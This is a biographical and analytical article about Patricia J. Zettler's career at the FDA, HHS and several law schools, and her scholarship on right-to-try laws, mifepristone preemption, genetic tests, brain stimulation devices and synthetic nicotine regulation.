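# Patricia J. Zettler: career and scholarship in food and drug law

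## Career: Stanford, the FDA, three law schools and the health department

Patricia J. Zettler is an American scholar of food and drug law, which covers the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the products it oversees. She holds the John W. Bricker professorship at Ohio State University's Moritz College of Law. According to her faculty biography, *Patricia J. Zettler*, she teaches administrative law, torts, FDA law and public health. She was an attorney for the FDA from 2009 to 2013 and a Deputy General Counsel at its parent department, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), from November 2023 to January 2025.

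Much of her writing concerns whether a state may depart from an FDA decision about a medicine, which products the agency may regulate, and how it should reach its decisions, including how much say politicians should have. These disputes all depend on a few legal ideas that lawyers in the field take for granted but most other people don't know.

### The FDA and the law it applies

*Perspective*, a 2025 article on the regulation of personalised nutrition, describes the FDA's job as protecting public health by ensuring the safety of food, drugs, biological products, medical devices, cosmetics and products that emit radiation. Congress added tobacco products in 2009. The agency's powers vary widely between these products. A company can start selling a new biscuit or lipstick without asking the FDA first, but it needs the agency's approval to sell a new drug.

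The FDA does not develop, test or manufacture drugs. The company runs the clinical trials and submits full reports, which the agency's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research reviews to decide whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, as *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians, explains. The approval covers particular uses, which the drug's labelling sets out along with doses and warnings. The approval can change later. In May 2016, for example, the FDA announced new safety labelling for fluoroquinolones, a family of antibiotics, after concluding that their side effects generally outweighed their benefits for patients with some common infections who had other options. In *Compassionate use of experimental therapies*, Zettler (2015) defended the requirement that companies show new medicines to be safe and effective before marketing them, calling it "critical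 for public health".

Whether a product is a drug depends largely on its intended use. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main statute in the field, drugs include articles "intended for use in the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment, or prevention of disease" and articles, other than food, intended to affect the structure or function of the body. The definition of a medical device has similar wording. Two chemically identical products can therefore have different legal status. Peppermint tea sold as a drink is a food, but the same tea sold as a treatment for diabetes is an unapproved drug. The FDA usually determines intended use from the seller's claims on labels and in advertising, though its regulations allow it to consider other evidence.

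Doctors may prescribe a marketed drug for purposes, doses or patients that its approved labelling does not cover. This off-label use is legal because, under a long-standing division of responsibility, the FDA regulates medical products while the states license doctors and oversee the practice of medicine. The doctrine took its modern form under Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's Chief Counsel from 1971 to 1975 and later Zettler's co-author. His website, *Peter Barton Hutt*, lists it among the achievements of his tenure.

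Companies have much less freedom than doctors. A manufacturer that promotes its drug for an unapproved use risks prosecution, and such cases have produced hundreds of millions of dollars in fines and settlements. In practice, it can be hard to tell what is allowed. In April 2019 Bloomberg asked Zettler about online start-ups using social media to sell the antidepressant sertraline for premature ejaculation and the blood-pressure drug propranolol for anxiety. "It's not clear to me that this is totally kosher," she replied, in remarks that Georgia State University reprinted. She distinguished between a company offering to connect customers with good doctors for social anxiety and one offering a doctor who would prescribe a specific drug, which the company would then ship.

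The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal law preempts, or displaces, a state law that conflicts with it. Sometimes Congress states in a statute that it preempts state law, as it did for medical devices in 1976. Sometimes federal regulation is so comprehensive that it leaves no room for state law. More often the dispute is about conflict, and a court asks whether anyone could obey both laws and whether the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Congress has never written a general preemption clause for prescription drugs, so courts have to infer how far federal drug law displaces state law, and lawyers disagree about the answer.

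### Stanford and the FDA's lawyers

Zettler took both her degrees at Stanford University, a bachelor's in psychology in 2002 and a law degree in 2009, according to Ohio State University's *Patricia Zettler*. Between 2004 and 2007, before she became a lawyer, she co-wrote at least four papers with Bernard Lo, a physician and ethicist at the University of California, San Francisco. Two, from 2004 and 2006, concerned how patients want their doctors to talk to them. The other two dealt with the ethics of human embryonic stem cell research and how universities should oversee it. Her published biographies do not list the post she held in those years. Her work returned to stem cells a decade later, when it dealt with treatments.

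Zettler joined the FDA in 2009, the year she finished law school, and worked in its Office of the Chief Counsel until 2013, according to a disclosure in her 2015 article. Her title was Associate Chief Counsel for Drugs. An associate chief counsel is a staff lawyer, not a deputy to the Chief Counsel, and the Food and Drug Law Institute, a non-profit membership organisation for the field, describes her FDA post as that of an attorney.

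Her main client was the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, the part of the FDA that decides on new drugs, though she also advised other offices in the agency and in HHS. Stanford Law School gives an unusually specific list of the subjects:

- drug safety
- the protection of people who take part in research
- access to investigational drugs, meaning drugs still in testing
- over-the-counter drugs
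- the advertising and promotion of prescription drugs
- incentives for developing antibiotics

New antibiotics tend to earn little because doctors hold them in reserve to slow the spread of resistance, so governments have looked for ways to make them worth developing. In 2012 Congress offered the makers of certain new antibiotics five extra years of protection from generic competition. Stanford's list does not name individual statutes or cases, so it is unclear whether Zettler worked on that law. She also coordinated the office's summer intern programme and interviewed law students and experienced lawyers for jobs.

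She returned to several of these subjects in her scholarship. One of her first articles after she left the agency was about access to investigational drugs, and in 2017 she published a long article on the consequences of letting companies promote off-label uses more freely.

The lawyers in the office where she worked sit on the FDA's campus in Silver Spring, Maryland, and work on FDA business, but they belong to HHS. The department's *Food and Drug Division Key Personnel*, last reviewed in November 2025, lists the office as a division of HHS's Office of the General Counsel, led by the Chief Counsel for the FDA, with one branch for litigation and another for reviewing the agency's programmes. The Chief Counsel reports to the General Counsel of HHS, so the FDA commissioner's legal advisers answer to someone outside the agency.

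That advice can shape policy as much as describe it. Hutt's four years as Chief Counsel are the best-known example. According to his website, he reinterpreted the 1938 statute to let the FDA issue binding regulations, then used that power to require nutrition labelling on about half the food supply and to set up a review of over-the-counter drugs. He also began the practice of adding an explanatory preamble to every FDA regulation. Few of his successors have had such an opportunity, and a staff attorney has far less scope to shape policy than they do.

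### Back to Stanford, then Georgia State

After the FDA, Zettler returned to Stanford as a fellow at the law school's Center for Law and the Biosciences, led by Professor Hank Greely. According to Stanford Law School, the centre studies the legal and social consequences of biotechnology discoveries through conferences, courses and research. The exact dates of the fellowship are not on record, but it must have fallen between her departure from the FDA in 2013 and the summer of 2015, when she was already at Georgia State. She and Greely published two short articles in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2014. One, written with Jacob Sherkow, was about the FDA and the genetic testing company 23andMe. The other was about state right-to-try laws, which let some patients seek investigational drugs without the FDA's permission.

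By July 2015 her publications listed her address as the Center for Law, Health & Society at Georgia State University College of Law, in Atlanta. The Association of American Law Schools announced her arrival in its health law newsletter, AALS (2015), noting that she had recently completed the Stanford fellowship. Georgia State had hired her and Timothy Lytton, an expert on food safety regulation, through a university-wide collaboration in regulatory science, the study of how regulators can best judge whether products are safe and work as they should. Her post was part of the university's Second Century Initiative, which Georgia State University College of Law's *Collaborations in Health Law and Policy* (2014) calls its signature programme for interdisciplinary research. For the law school's earlier health awards under the initiative, the university had created groups of related posts across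 several departments instead of filling vacancies one at a time. Zettler and Lytton published a book chapter on chemicals in food in 2023, some years after she had left Georgia State.

Zettler became an established scholar at Georgia State. In 2015 the American Society of Law, Medicine and Ethics gave her its Health Law Scholar Award. In 2017 the *Indiana Law Journal* published "Pharmaceutical Federalism", her long article on the states and the regulation of medicines. Articles on synthetic nicotine, do-it-yourself gene editing and the federal right-to-try law followed in 2018 and 2019. She was still on the faculty in January 2019, when Georgia State University's *2CI Scholar on the FDA's Current Regulatory Oversight Process for Opioids* (2019) drew attention to her work with colleagues on opioid approvals, and in April, when Bloomberg called her about the start-ups.

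### Ohio State

The date of her move to Ohio State is less certain, but it came after April 2019. She started as an assistant professor, the rank given in *Approving Opioids*, the Hall Center for Law and Health's introduction to an online lecture she gave. By December 2022 the Food and Drug Law Institute listed her as an associate professor. She already held the Bricker professorship when the university announced her appointment to HHS, a post she took up in November 2023. Friends and associates of John Bricker, a former governor of Ohio and US senator, established the endowed professorship in July 1969, according to Ohio State University's *Michael E. Moritz College of Law*.

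Zettler also belongs to two research groups at the university. One is the law school's Drug Enforcement and Policy Center, which studies illicit drug laws and proposals to reform them. She was its acting academic director in spring 2025, just after she returned from Washington, and her biography lists no later term in that role.

The other group is the Cancer Control Program of Ohio State's Comprehensive Cancer Center. Cancer control research aims to prevent cancer and reduce its harm across a population, so knowledge of tobacco law is useful there. Her profile there, OSUCCC – James' *Patricia J Zettler, JD*, lists her interests as the overlap between state and FDA regulation, free-speech limits on the regulation of tobacco and drug companies, cancer patients' access to investigational drugs, the classification of products as drugs or tobacco products, cannabis, and psychedelics. She has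 done much of her tobacco research with public health researchers at Ohio State, including Micah Berman, who has also written with her on opioids and the emergency authorisation of COVID-19 products.

### Deputy General Counsel of HHS

Zettler went on leave from Ohio State in November 2023 to become a Deputy General Counsel of HHS under the Biden administration. The Office of the General Counsel advises and represents the health secretary and the department's agencies, according to Ohio State University Moritz College of Law's *Professor Patti Zettler appointed as Deputy General Counsel*. Zettler handled the FDA portfolio. A decade earlier, she had been a staff lawyer at the FDA, specializing in drugs.

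According to her Ohio State biography, Zettler helped advance and implement important FDA regulations and policies in this job, and advised HHS, the FDA and other parts of the federal government on a wide range of issues. She also worked with the Department of Justice, whose lawyers represent the FDA in court, on litigation involving the agency. The University of Utah College of Law's *Lee E. Teitelbaum Utah Law Review Symposium* (2025) includes a nearly identical biography for a September 2025 conference. Neither biography mentions a specific rule, policy or case, so they provide no basis for crediting or blaming her for any particular FDA decision during those fourteen months. She left in January 2025, the month the administration ended.

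### The casebook, prizes and outside service

Law students are most likely to know Zettler from *Food and Drug Law: Cases and Materials*. It is a casebook, the standard American law school textbook, which collects court decisions and other legal documents with the editors' commentary. Zettler joined Hutt, the late Richard Merrill, Lewis Grossman, Nathan Cortez and Erika Lietzan for the fifth edition, which Foundation Press published in 2022. Grossman, a co-author, calls it the leading text in the field in his biography for the Utah conference. The book does have a strong pedigree, since Hutt and then Merrill served as the FDA's Chief Counsel. An updated and abridged version by the same six people is due in 2027, according to Cortez's curriculum vitae at Southern Methodist University, SMU (2026).

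Zettler has published more than 65 articles in law reviews and in medical and scientific journals, according to her Utah biography. Ohio State gave her its Early Career Distinguished Scholar Award in 2023.

Zettler has also served on the board of directors of the Food and Drug Law Institute and on the Ohio State Bar Association's specialty board for administrative agency law. At the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, she has been a member of the Board on Health Sciences Policy and of a committee that reviewed how the government prepares drugs, vaccines and other supplies for public health emergencies. She was also a consultant to the National Academies committee on pain management and prescription opioid abuse. She served on the task force that revised the International Society for Stem Cell Research's research guidelines. At the International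 Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, she has chaired the ethics committee and its subcommittee on expanded access, the FDA's programme for giving investigational drugs to seriously ill patients outside clinical trials.

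## May states depart from FDA decisions? Right-to-try laws and mifepristone

State right-to-try laws offer patients access to drugs the FDA has not approved, while many state abortion laws restrict or ban mifepristone, which the FDA has approved. Zettler has criticised both. She thinks right-to-try laws do little for patients, and she argues that federal law preempts much of the state regulation of mifepristone.

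### The right to try

The right-to-try movement followed a failed lawsuit against the FDA. The Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs, a group of parents of terminally ill children, sued over drugs that had passed phase 1 trials, which are small early studies that test mainly for toxicity. *Nudging the FDA* (The American Interest, 2014) summarises the group's claim that the government was depriving dying patients of life and liberty without due process of law by making it illegal to sell these drugs before approval. The alliance first won in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., but the full court ruled against it in 2007.

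In cases like this, courts ask whether the claimed right has deep roots in the country's history. The judges looked as far back as a 1736 Virginia law that made medical practitioners disclose the ingredients of the drugs they dispensed. Zettler examined the courts' use of this history in a 2010 article with Seema Shah, "From a Constitutional Right to a Policy of Exceptions". As the title suggests, the ruling left patients with no right to an investigational drug, but they could ask the FDA to make an exception.

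Expanded access is that exception. If a patient with advanced cancer has run out of approved drugs, for example, her doctor first asks a company for its experimental one, which the company is free to refuse. If the company agrees, the treatment still needs FDA authorisation. The FDA looks for a serious illness, no comparable or satisfactory approved treatment, and some evidence that the drug might help, though far less than approval requires. An institutional review board, which is an independent ethics committee, also reviews the plan, and the patient gives informed consent. According to Zettler's *Pharmaceutical Federalism* (2017), the FDA authorises about 99% of requests.

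State right-to-try laws follow a model bill from the Goldwater Institute, which campaigns for limited government. A patient would still have to persuade the company to provide the drug. The drug must have finished phase 1, her doctor must document her illness, and she must give informed consent. But she only has to have *considered* the approved treatments, and neither the FDA nor an ethics committee reviews the request. The company may charge her for the drug, and her insurer need not pay. The state medical board can't discipline her doctor just for recommending the drug.

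Supporters' best argument is that someone with months to live can't wait for a drug to finish its trials. They say the FDA's process is slow and burdensome even when the agency says yes. They also believe that people have a right to try to save their own lives, which no regulator should override. The 99% figure shows that the FDA rarely refuses, but it leaves out patients whose doctors never applied. Supporters can also fairly ask what requiring permission achieves if almost every request is granted.

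Zettler first wrote about the state laws in 2014, in the article with Greely whose title referred to their "strange allure". Her 2017 article gives the fuller legal analysis. The constitutional argument had already lost in the Abigail Alliance case. More importantly, a state can't suspend federal law, so a company that supplied a drug under a state law alone would still violate the FDA's rules. Drug companies need the FDA's approval to do business, so they have little reason to take that risk. More than thirty states had passed right-to-try laws by early 2017, yet Zettler found no convincing evidence that any patient had received a drug through one without the FDA's involvement. A Goldwater representative told Congress in 2016 that more than twenty patients had, but it was unclear whether the FDA had authorised those treatments too.

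This weakness helps protect the state laws in court. A company can obey both sets of rules by following the stricter federal ones, and it is hard to show that a state law nobody uses obstructs a federal programme.

Zettler suggests that states may pass such laws to push federal policy. Her clearest example is a 2004 California law that required companies to record every stop a drug makes on its way to the pharmacy. The law never fully took effect, and it provided for its own replacement by federal rules. In 2013, Congress passed a law creating a similar national system.

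In 2018, a year after Zettler's article, Congress passed a federal Right to Try Act that removed the need for FDA permission, which state laws could not do. Patients qualify if they have a life-threatening illness, have exhausted approved treatments and can't join a trial of the drug. The company can still refuse to provide it. Zettler, Holly Fernandez Lynch and Ameet Sarpatwari responded that year with a *JAMA* article on carrying out the act in patients' interests. Ohio State University Moritz College of Law also lists a follow-up on the "gatekeeping obligations" of cancer doctors. Those obligations matter because the act takes the FDA and the ethics committee out of the process, leaving the treating doctor as one of the few people who can stop a bad request.

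### Regulating products and regulating practice

Zettler has argued for years that the line between medical products, which the FDA regulates, and medical practice, which the states regulate, is too blurry to divide federal from state authority the way lawyers want it to.

In *Toward Coherent Federal Oversight of Medicine* (2015), Zettler proposed a different test, under which the federal government should step in when medical practice contributes to a national public health problem that the states can't deal with themselves. Her example was antibiotic resistance. Careless prescribing in one state breeds resistant bacteria that spread to others, so even a state with strict rules can't protect its own residents. Zettler thought this test would be more principled and transparent than the existing patchwork.

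The 2017 article argues that, under existing law, FDA decisions can displace state rules, even those written as rules for doctors and pharmacists. Its main evidence comes from two court cases.

In October 2013 the FDA approved Zohydro, a strong opioid painkiller with no feature to stop people from crushing it for a quick high. Twenty-eight state attorneys general asked the agency to reconsider. In 2014 Massachusetts prohibited doctors from prescribing the drug and pharmacists from dispensing it. The state said it was regulating medical practice, but Judge Rya Zobel blocked the ban, reasoning that the FDA could not make drugs available to the public if states could overrule its approvals. Massachusetts then restricted the drug instead, for example by requiring doctors to document that other pain treatments were inadequate. Zobel declined to block the restrictions, but said the manufacturer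 could still win if it proved that they affected the drug's availability.

The other case concerned a Maine law that exempted pharmacies in Canada, Britain and three other countries from the state's licensing rules so that residents could buy cheap medicines from them. Judge Nancy Torresen struck the law down in 2015 because she concluded that Congress had reserved the regulation of drug imports for the federal government.

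Both judges considered the state rule's purpose and effect, not just its form. Zettler thinks they were right, since nothing in the Constitution stops Congress from letting the FDA affect medical practice. She also points out that regulating drugs and regulating medical practice have always overlapped. The 1736 Virginia law, which the Abigail Alliance court treated as early drug regulation, was a rule for practitioners. Still, two trial court decisions are limited support for a general theory, and one of them involved foreign trade, where federal power is unusually strong. Zettler acknowledges these limits and says that the cases give no categorical answer about when federal law preempts a state drug law.

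### Testing a mifepristone restriction

Mifepristone, taken with a second drug, misoprostol, ends an early pregnancy. The FDA approved it in 2000 and has controlled it more tightly than most drugs since. It now does so through a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a set of safety conditions the agency can impose when it thinks a drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. The conditions formally bind the manufacturer, but doctors and pharmacists carry out many of them.

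The FDA has loosened these conditions. In 2016 it extended the approved use from seven weeks of pregnancy to ten, let clinicians other than physicians prescribe the drug, and cut the required visits from three to one. In 2021 it stopped enforcing the in-person requirement during the pandemic, then announced that it would drop the requirement altogether, which it formally did in January 2023.

Mississippi restricted mifepristone more tightly than the FDA did. Its 2013 law required a physician to examine the patient, who then had to wait 24 hours, swallow the drug at an abortion facility in the physician's presence, and have a follow-up appointment 14 days later. Zettler first argued against such rules with Sarpatwari in *State Restrictions on Mifepristone Access* (2022), published a few months before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's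 Health Organization*. After that ruling, Zettler, Beckmeyer and colleagues extended the argument to outright bans in *Mifepristone, preemption, and public health federalism* (2022), using Mississippi as their test case for lesser restrictions.

The four kinds of preemption fare differently against the Mississippi rules:

- **Express preemption** is unavailable, because Congress wrote no such clause for prescription drugs.
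- **Field preemption** is hard to show, because states have regulated medicines since colonial times and Congress knows it. When it rewrote the drug approval rules in 1962, it said that the changes would invalidate state law only where there was a "direct and positive conflict".
- **Impossibility preemption** fails, because everyone can obey both laws: the manufacturer follows the REMS, while Mississippi's doctors follow the state's extra rules.
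- **Obstacle preemption**, which protects Congress's aims, is where Zettler and colleagues put their weight.

Their obstacle argument depends on the wording of the REMS statute. Congress told the FDA to weigh a drug's risks against its benefits, but also to avoid conditions that are "unduly burdensome on patient access" and to limit the burden on the health system. The FDA did this for mifepristone, and after reviewing the evidence it dropped several requirements that it had once shared with Mississippi. A state that restores them is redoing the weighing that Congress assigned to the FDA. *FDA preemption of conflicting state drug regulation and the looming battle* adds that Congress specifically considered the approval of mifepristone when it debated the REMS law in 2007.

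Zettler and her colleagues think impossibility becomes a serious argument too when a state bans mifepristone. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), a company could not meet a state's demands without changing its drug or labelling, which federal law did not allow it to do on its own. The Supreme Court said the company did not have to leave the market to resolve the conflict. Zettler and her colleagues argue that a state ban puts mifepristone's manufacturer in the same position.

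This is less secure than it looks. Most such laws apply to doctors, and Zettler herself had written in 2017 that states might escape an impossibility challenge by regulating doctors. Massachusetts left Zohydro's manufacturer free to sell the drug but made sure there would be no buyers.

The argument gets harder still when a state bans mifepristone on moral grounds, which the FDA has no general authority to consider. Zettler and colleagues say this limit supports their argument, because Congress wanted a national market based only on technical judgements about safety and effectiveness. But the limit could equally mean that Congress was leaving moral questions to the states. They concede that a ban on all abortions, by drug or by surgery, is the most difficult case.

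### The opposing view

Huber (2023) considers the same four kinds of preemption in *Preemption Exemption*, a student article in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, and concludes that none defeats a state ban. Huber argues that Congress created the FDA to keep bad drugs off the market, and that approval allows a company to sell a drug but does not guarantee that people everywhere can buy it.

That is a good reading of the approval rules, but the REMS statute is a problem for it because the text mentions patient access. Huber's side can reply that the access language limits what the FDA may demand and doesn't mention the states. This seems to be the crux of the dispute, and the statute does not resolve it.

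Other scholars take intermediate positions. Sharkey and Kenny, in *FDA Leads, States Must Follow*, would stop states from banning any approved drug, whether for medical or moral reasons, but would let them add rules that complement the FDA's. According to The Regulatory Review's *Evaluating FDA Preemption of State Drug Regulation*, a state with new evidence of a risk would have to take it to the agency first. Sharkey and Kenny list general abortion bans among the limits of their model. Whelan, in *Is Preemption the Cure for Healthcare Federalism's Restrictions on Medication Abortion?*, finds current law unclear and wants Congress to write an express preemption clause, with exemptions for states that have a particular local need.

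### What preemption might cost

Zettler and colleagues don't want the FDA to displace all state regulation of medicines. They value lawsuits by injured patients, which provide compensation and reveal safety information the agency may have missed. But if a REMS overrides extra state conditions, a manufacturer could argue that the REMS also blocks a suit over inadequate warnings.

State opioid rules could be vulnerable too. Ohio requires doctors to sign treatment agreements with certain patients who take opioids. The FDA published a model agreement in 2012 but never made one a condition of its opioid REMS. Ohio's requirement looks a lot like Mississippi's, which added steps that the FDA had considered and left out.

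The article suggests that the damage could be limited. The FDA has documented its reasons for the mifepristone conditions unusually well, so a court could rule on that record without affecting other drugs. *The US Food and Drug Administration's Regulation of Mifepristone* (2026), a later review of 5,239 pages of agency documents, supports the point about the record. It found that the FDA had generally followed the approach its own scientists favoured. Earlier Supreme Court rulings also already block many claims against makers of generic drugs, which account for about 90% of the drugs dispensed in the United States, so there are fewer claims left to lose. And a state can have an effect even if it loses in court. Zohydro's manufacturer had developed a version that was harder to abuse by January 2015, less than a year after Massachusetts lost.

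This works for some state laws but not others. A REMS with little documentation would give a court little reason to strike down requirements a state added. But the opioid agreements are a real problem, and the paper's last answer is that experts disagree about whether those rules do any good, while they largely agree that abortion restrictions do harm. That may be a good reason to bring the mifepristone cases, but it doesn't give a judge a legal test for distinguishing the two kinds of rules.

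### The courts so far

GenBioPro, which makes generic mifepristone, challenged Mississippi's rules in 2020 and dropped the case in August 2022. It then sued West Virginia, which bans almost all abortions. On July 15, 2025, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled 2–1 against the company. According to Bloomberg Government's *West Virginia Gets Go-Ahead to Regulate Abortion Pill's Use* (2025), the Fourth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to allow such restrictions on mifepristone.

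The majority rejected GenBioPro's claim that Congress had taken over the whole field of access to drugs that have a restrictive REMS. It wrote that the state's abortion law and the federal REMS law "operate in different fields" (quoted in the legal blog Religion Clause, 2025), since the state law regulates whether abortions happen and the federal law regulates drug safety.

The ruling is a serious setback for Zettler's position, but it concerned the type of law that she and her colleagues had called the hardest to challenge. It doesn't necessarily decide whether a state that allows abortion can add its own safety steps. Greer Donley, a law professor who has written with Zettler about mifepristone, told Bloomberg Government that the decision "theoretically provides support for banning other FDA-approved drugs". WORLD's *No backdoor abortion mandate*, which supports the ruling, argues that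 GenBioPro's theory would have wiped out state limits on opioid doses. Zettler and her colleagues had raised a similar problem themselves.

Opponents of abortion have also challenged the FDA's decisions directly. In *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine v. FDA*, filed in November 2022, a group of doctors and medical associations persuaded a Texas judge to suspend the FDA's approval of mifepristone. The Fifth Circuit appeals court left the approval in place but sided with the plaintiffs on the FDA's later decisions to loosen the conditions on the drug's use. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw the case out because the plaintiffs had not shown that the FDA's actions were likely to injure them. Zettler co-wrote two medical journal articles about the case in 2023, one of them on its consequences for drug regulation beyond abortion.

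Louisiana brought another challenge in October 2025, arguing that mail-order mifepristone undermines its abortion ban. In April 2026, a district court paused the case and refused to reinstate the in-person requirement in the meantime, according to the National Women's Law Center's *Louisiana v. FDA Factsheet* (2026). In May, Doctors for America's *Courts Again Disregard Clinical Evidence, Science, and Regulatory Authority to Restrict Access* (2026) reported that the Fifth Circuit had then temporarily reinstated the requirement nationwide. The appeal was still pending on July 22, when New York and other states filed a brief supporting the FDA.

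The outcome also affects Zettler's preemption argument against rules like Mississippi's, because that argument depends on the FDA having considered the in-person steps and dropped them. If a court permanently restores those steps, or the FDA restores them itself, a state that requires them will no longer contradict the agency.

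## Which products may the FDA regulate? Genetic tests, brain stimulators and synthetic nicotine

Everyone in the mifepristone litigation agrees that mifepristone is a drug, but many of the other products Zettler has written about are harder to classify. Sellers often have good reason to argue that these products are neither drugs nor devices, since they could then often be sold without the FDA's permission. *FDA Jurisdiction* (Grossman, Merrill and Hutt, 2008) starts from the four categories in the 1938 Act: food, drugs, cosmetics and medical devices. The agency has taken on more categories since then, but it cannot regulate a product that fits none of them, however dangerous the product is.

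### Genetic tests

The California company 23andMe sold a genetic test by mail. Customers mailed in a saliva sample, and the company checked their DNA for common single-letter variants and told them what these might mean for their health. On November 22, 2013, the FDA told the company to stop marketing the service.

In its warning letter *23andMe, Inc. 11/22/13* (2013), the FDA started with the company's website, which offered reports on 254 diseases and conditions and called the service a "first step in prevention" for illnesses such as diabetes and breast cancer. The agency reasoned that these claims were enough to make the kit a device. Most of the advertised uses were also new, so the company needed either full approval or a "de novo" classification, a route for new devices that pose less risk, but it had neither.

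The FDA was most worried about wrong results. A woman wrongly told that she had a BRCA variant that raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer might have surgery she didn't need. Someone taking the blood thinner warfarin might change the dose because of a faulty drug-response report, and then bleed or develop a clot. After more than fourteen meetings and hundreds of emails since 2009, the agency said it still had no assurance that the tests worked. It had treated 23andMe's two 2012 applications as withdrawn because the company never supplied the missing information. It had heard nothing from the company since May, and in that time 23andMe had launched television commercials.

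Hank Greely, Zettler's former colleague at Stanford, thought a challenge to the FDA's jurisdiction would probably lose. In Stanford Law School's *The FDA Drops an Anvil on 23andMe*, he also pointed out that the same analysis would have escaped review if a doctor had collected the saliva with her own equipment instead of 23andMe's tube. The FDA regulated test kits but left alone the tests that laboratories developed and ran themselves on samples from doctors. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to end that exemption, but a federal court in Texas struck it down the following year.

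That verdict on jurisdiction was Greely's own. In *23andMe, the Food and Drug Administration, and the Future of Genetic Testing* (2014), Zettler, Jacob Sherkow and Greely examined the letter's consequences. They concluded that it had effectively halted health-related genetic testing sold directly to American consumers. The letter came as widespread DNA sequencing in clinics was approaching, and they expected it to help change which tests patients could get and how.

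Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, thought the agency had gone too far. In Duke Today's *FDA Overreached in Ordering 23andMe to Stop Selling DNA Tests*, she argued that 23andMe gave people probabilities, not diagnoses, and that information doesn't become a medical device just because it can help with a diagnosis. She said people also make health decisions based on their fitness trackers, and asked whether Fitbit and Nike would get letters too.

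The point about diagnosis is weak, because the definition also covers prevention, which 23andMe had advertised. The objection about fitness trackers is better. A device that encourages people to exercise is arguably intended to affect the body, and in 2013 the statute had no exception for wellness products. The FDA dealt with much of this problem in 2016 by announcing that it would not enforce its device rules against low-risk wellness products. That policy covers step counters but not tests for cancer risk.

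The 2013 letter only delayed 23andMe. In February 2015 the FDA let the company sell a test that tells prospective parents whether they carry the gene for Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. In April 2017 it allowed reports on the risk of ten conditions, including Parkinson's disease and late-onset Alzheimer's. In March 2018 it allowed a BRCA test, but only for three of more than a thousand variants, so someone who tests negative may still carry a dangerous variant. In 2019 Zettler and Tony Yang wrote about the FDA's "regulatory shift" on cancer tests.

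### Brain stimulation and home gene editing

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) sends a weak electric current into the brain through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers have tested it as a treatment for depression. Companies also sell tDCS headsets to healthy people who want to concentrate better or improve their athletic performance, though it is uncertain how well tDCS works for them.

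A brain stimulation headset sold to treat depression is clearly a device. If the same headset is sold to improve concentration, it is not meant to treat a disease, so the FDA has to rely on the part of the device definition that covers effects on the body. The FDA has a harder time regulating a headset whose seller makes no claims about what it does.

Anna Wexler, who studies home brain stimulation, had argued that existing laws could cover consumer tDCS if someone enforced them, but she doubted that the FDA could reach every product. In *What Lies Ahead for FDA Regulation of tDCS Products?*, Zettler (2016) replied that headsets sold to healthy people are devices too. She also raised the possibility that the FDA could be less strict with products that healthy people choose freely.

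Zettler gave more detail in *Non-Therapeutic Uses and the FDA* (2018), a draft of her 2021 article "The FDA's Power Over Non-Therapeutic Uses of Drugs and Devices". She wrote that the known risks of tDCS are not especially serious but include skin burns, so the headsets don't clearly qualify as low-risk wellness products. She suggested that they might need specific controls, such as consumer warnings, and that makers might use the de novo route. The FDA held a public meeting on brain stimulation in 2015, but by the time of the draft it seemed to be leaving the enhancement products alone.

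Regulation could also affect what people learn about tDCS. Wexler and a co-author had considered whether researchers could pool home users' experiences, but warned that users' devices and goals varied too much for easy conclusions. Zettler responded in *tDCS Research in a World With FDA Regulation* by considering how FDA oversight might change both this kind of research and companies' own studies.

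Home gene editing is a harder case because there may be no seller. CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, has made editing cheap enough for amateurs, and a few have experimented on themselves, including one who tried to make his skin glow. Material meant to change the body in this way fits the definition of a drug even if it treats no disease. The FDA's authority depends on a link to interstate commerce, but Zettler notes that this rarely matters because it is enough for one component to have crossed a state line. In 2014 a federal appeals court found such a link even for a procedure that used a patient's own stem cells.

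Federal drug law can in theory apply to what people do at home, but in practice the FDA has targeted suppliers. In November 2017 it warned that selling do-it-yourself gene therapy kits was illegal. Zettler, Christi Guerrini and Sherkow wrote about regulating genetic biohacking in *Science* in 2019 and in a 2021 chapter on finding a "regulatory balance". Zettler has also looked beyond the FDA. Moritz College of Law's *Patricia J. Zettler, B.A., J.D* lists a 2020 article with seven co-authors on building a "trust architecture" for do-it-yourself biology, and a 2022 article on how states regulate biomedical research by amateurs.

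### Synthetic nicotine

When Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, it defined tobacco products as those "made or derived from tobacco". That included most e-cigarettes, because manufacturers usually extracted the nicotine in the liquid from tobacco leaves. But chemists can also make nicotine without tobacco, and a company that used this synthetic nicotine could argue that the FDA's tobacco rules didn't apply to its product.

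Zettler, Natalie Hemmerich and Micah Berman identified this gap in "Closing the Regulatory Gap for Synthetic Nicotine Products" (2018) and proposed that the FDA regulate the products as drugs instead. Nicotine plainly affects how the body functions. Under the statute, a tobacco product can't also be a drug, but that exclusion doesn't apply to a product with no tobacco in it.

The FDA would still have to prove what the product was intended to do, and a careful seller would avoid mentioning nicotine's effects. The agency faced this problem in 1996, when it tried to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug and used their design as evidence. The Supreme Court rejected the attempt in 2000 but, as Zettler points out, did not disagree with the argument about design. The FDA also thinks that calling a cigarette "satisfying" implies that it delivers an active dose of nicotine.

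The bigger drawback of the drug theory is that it would have amounted to a ban for most sellers, since it is hard to see how a fruit-flavoured vape for recreational use could win approval as a drug. The test for new tobacco products is instead whether allowing them is appropriate for protecting public health, which leaves room for a product that helps smokers give up cigarettes.

In 2021 Puff Bar, a disposable e-cigarette popular with teenagers, switched to synthetic nicotine. In March 2022 Congress closed the gap that Zettler and her co-authors had identified, using tobacco law rather than drug law, by extending the definition of a tobacco product to cover nicotine "from any source". The change took effect in April, and manufacturers had until mid-May to apply for permission to keep selling their products.

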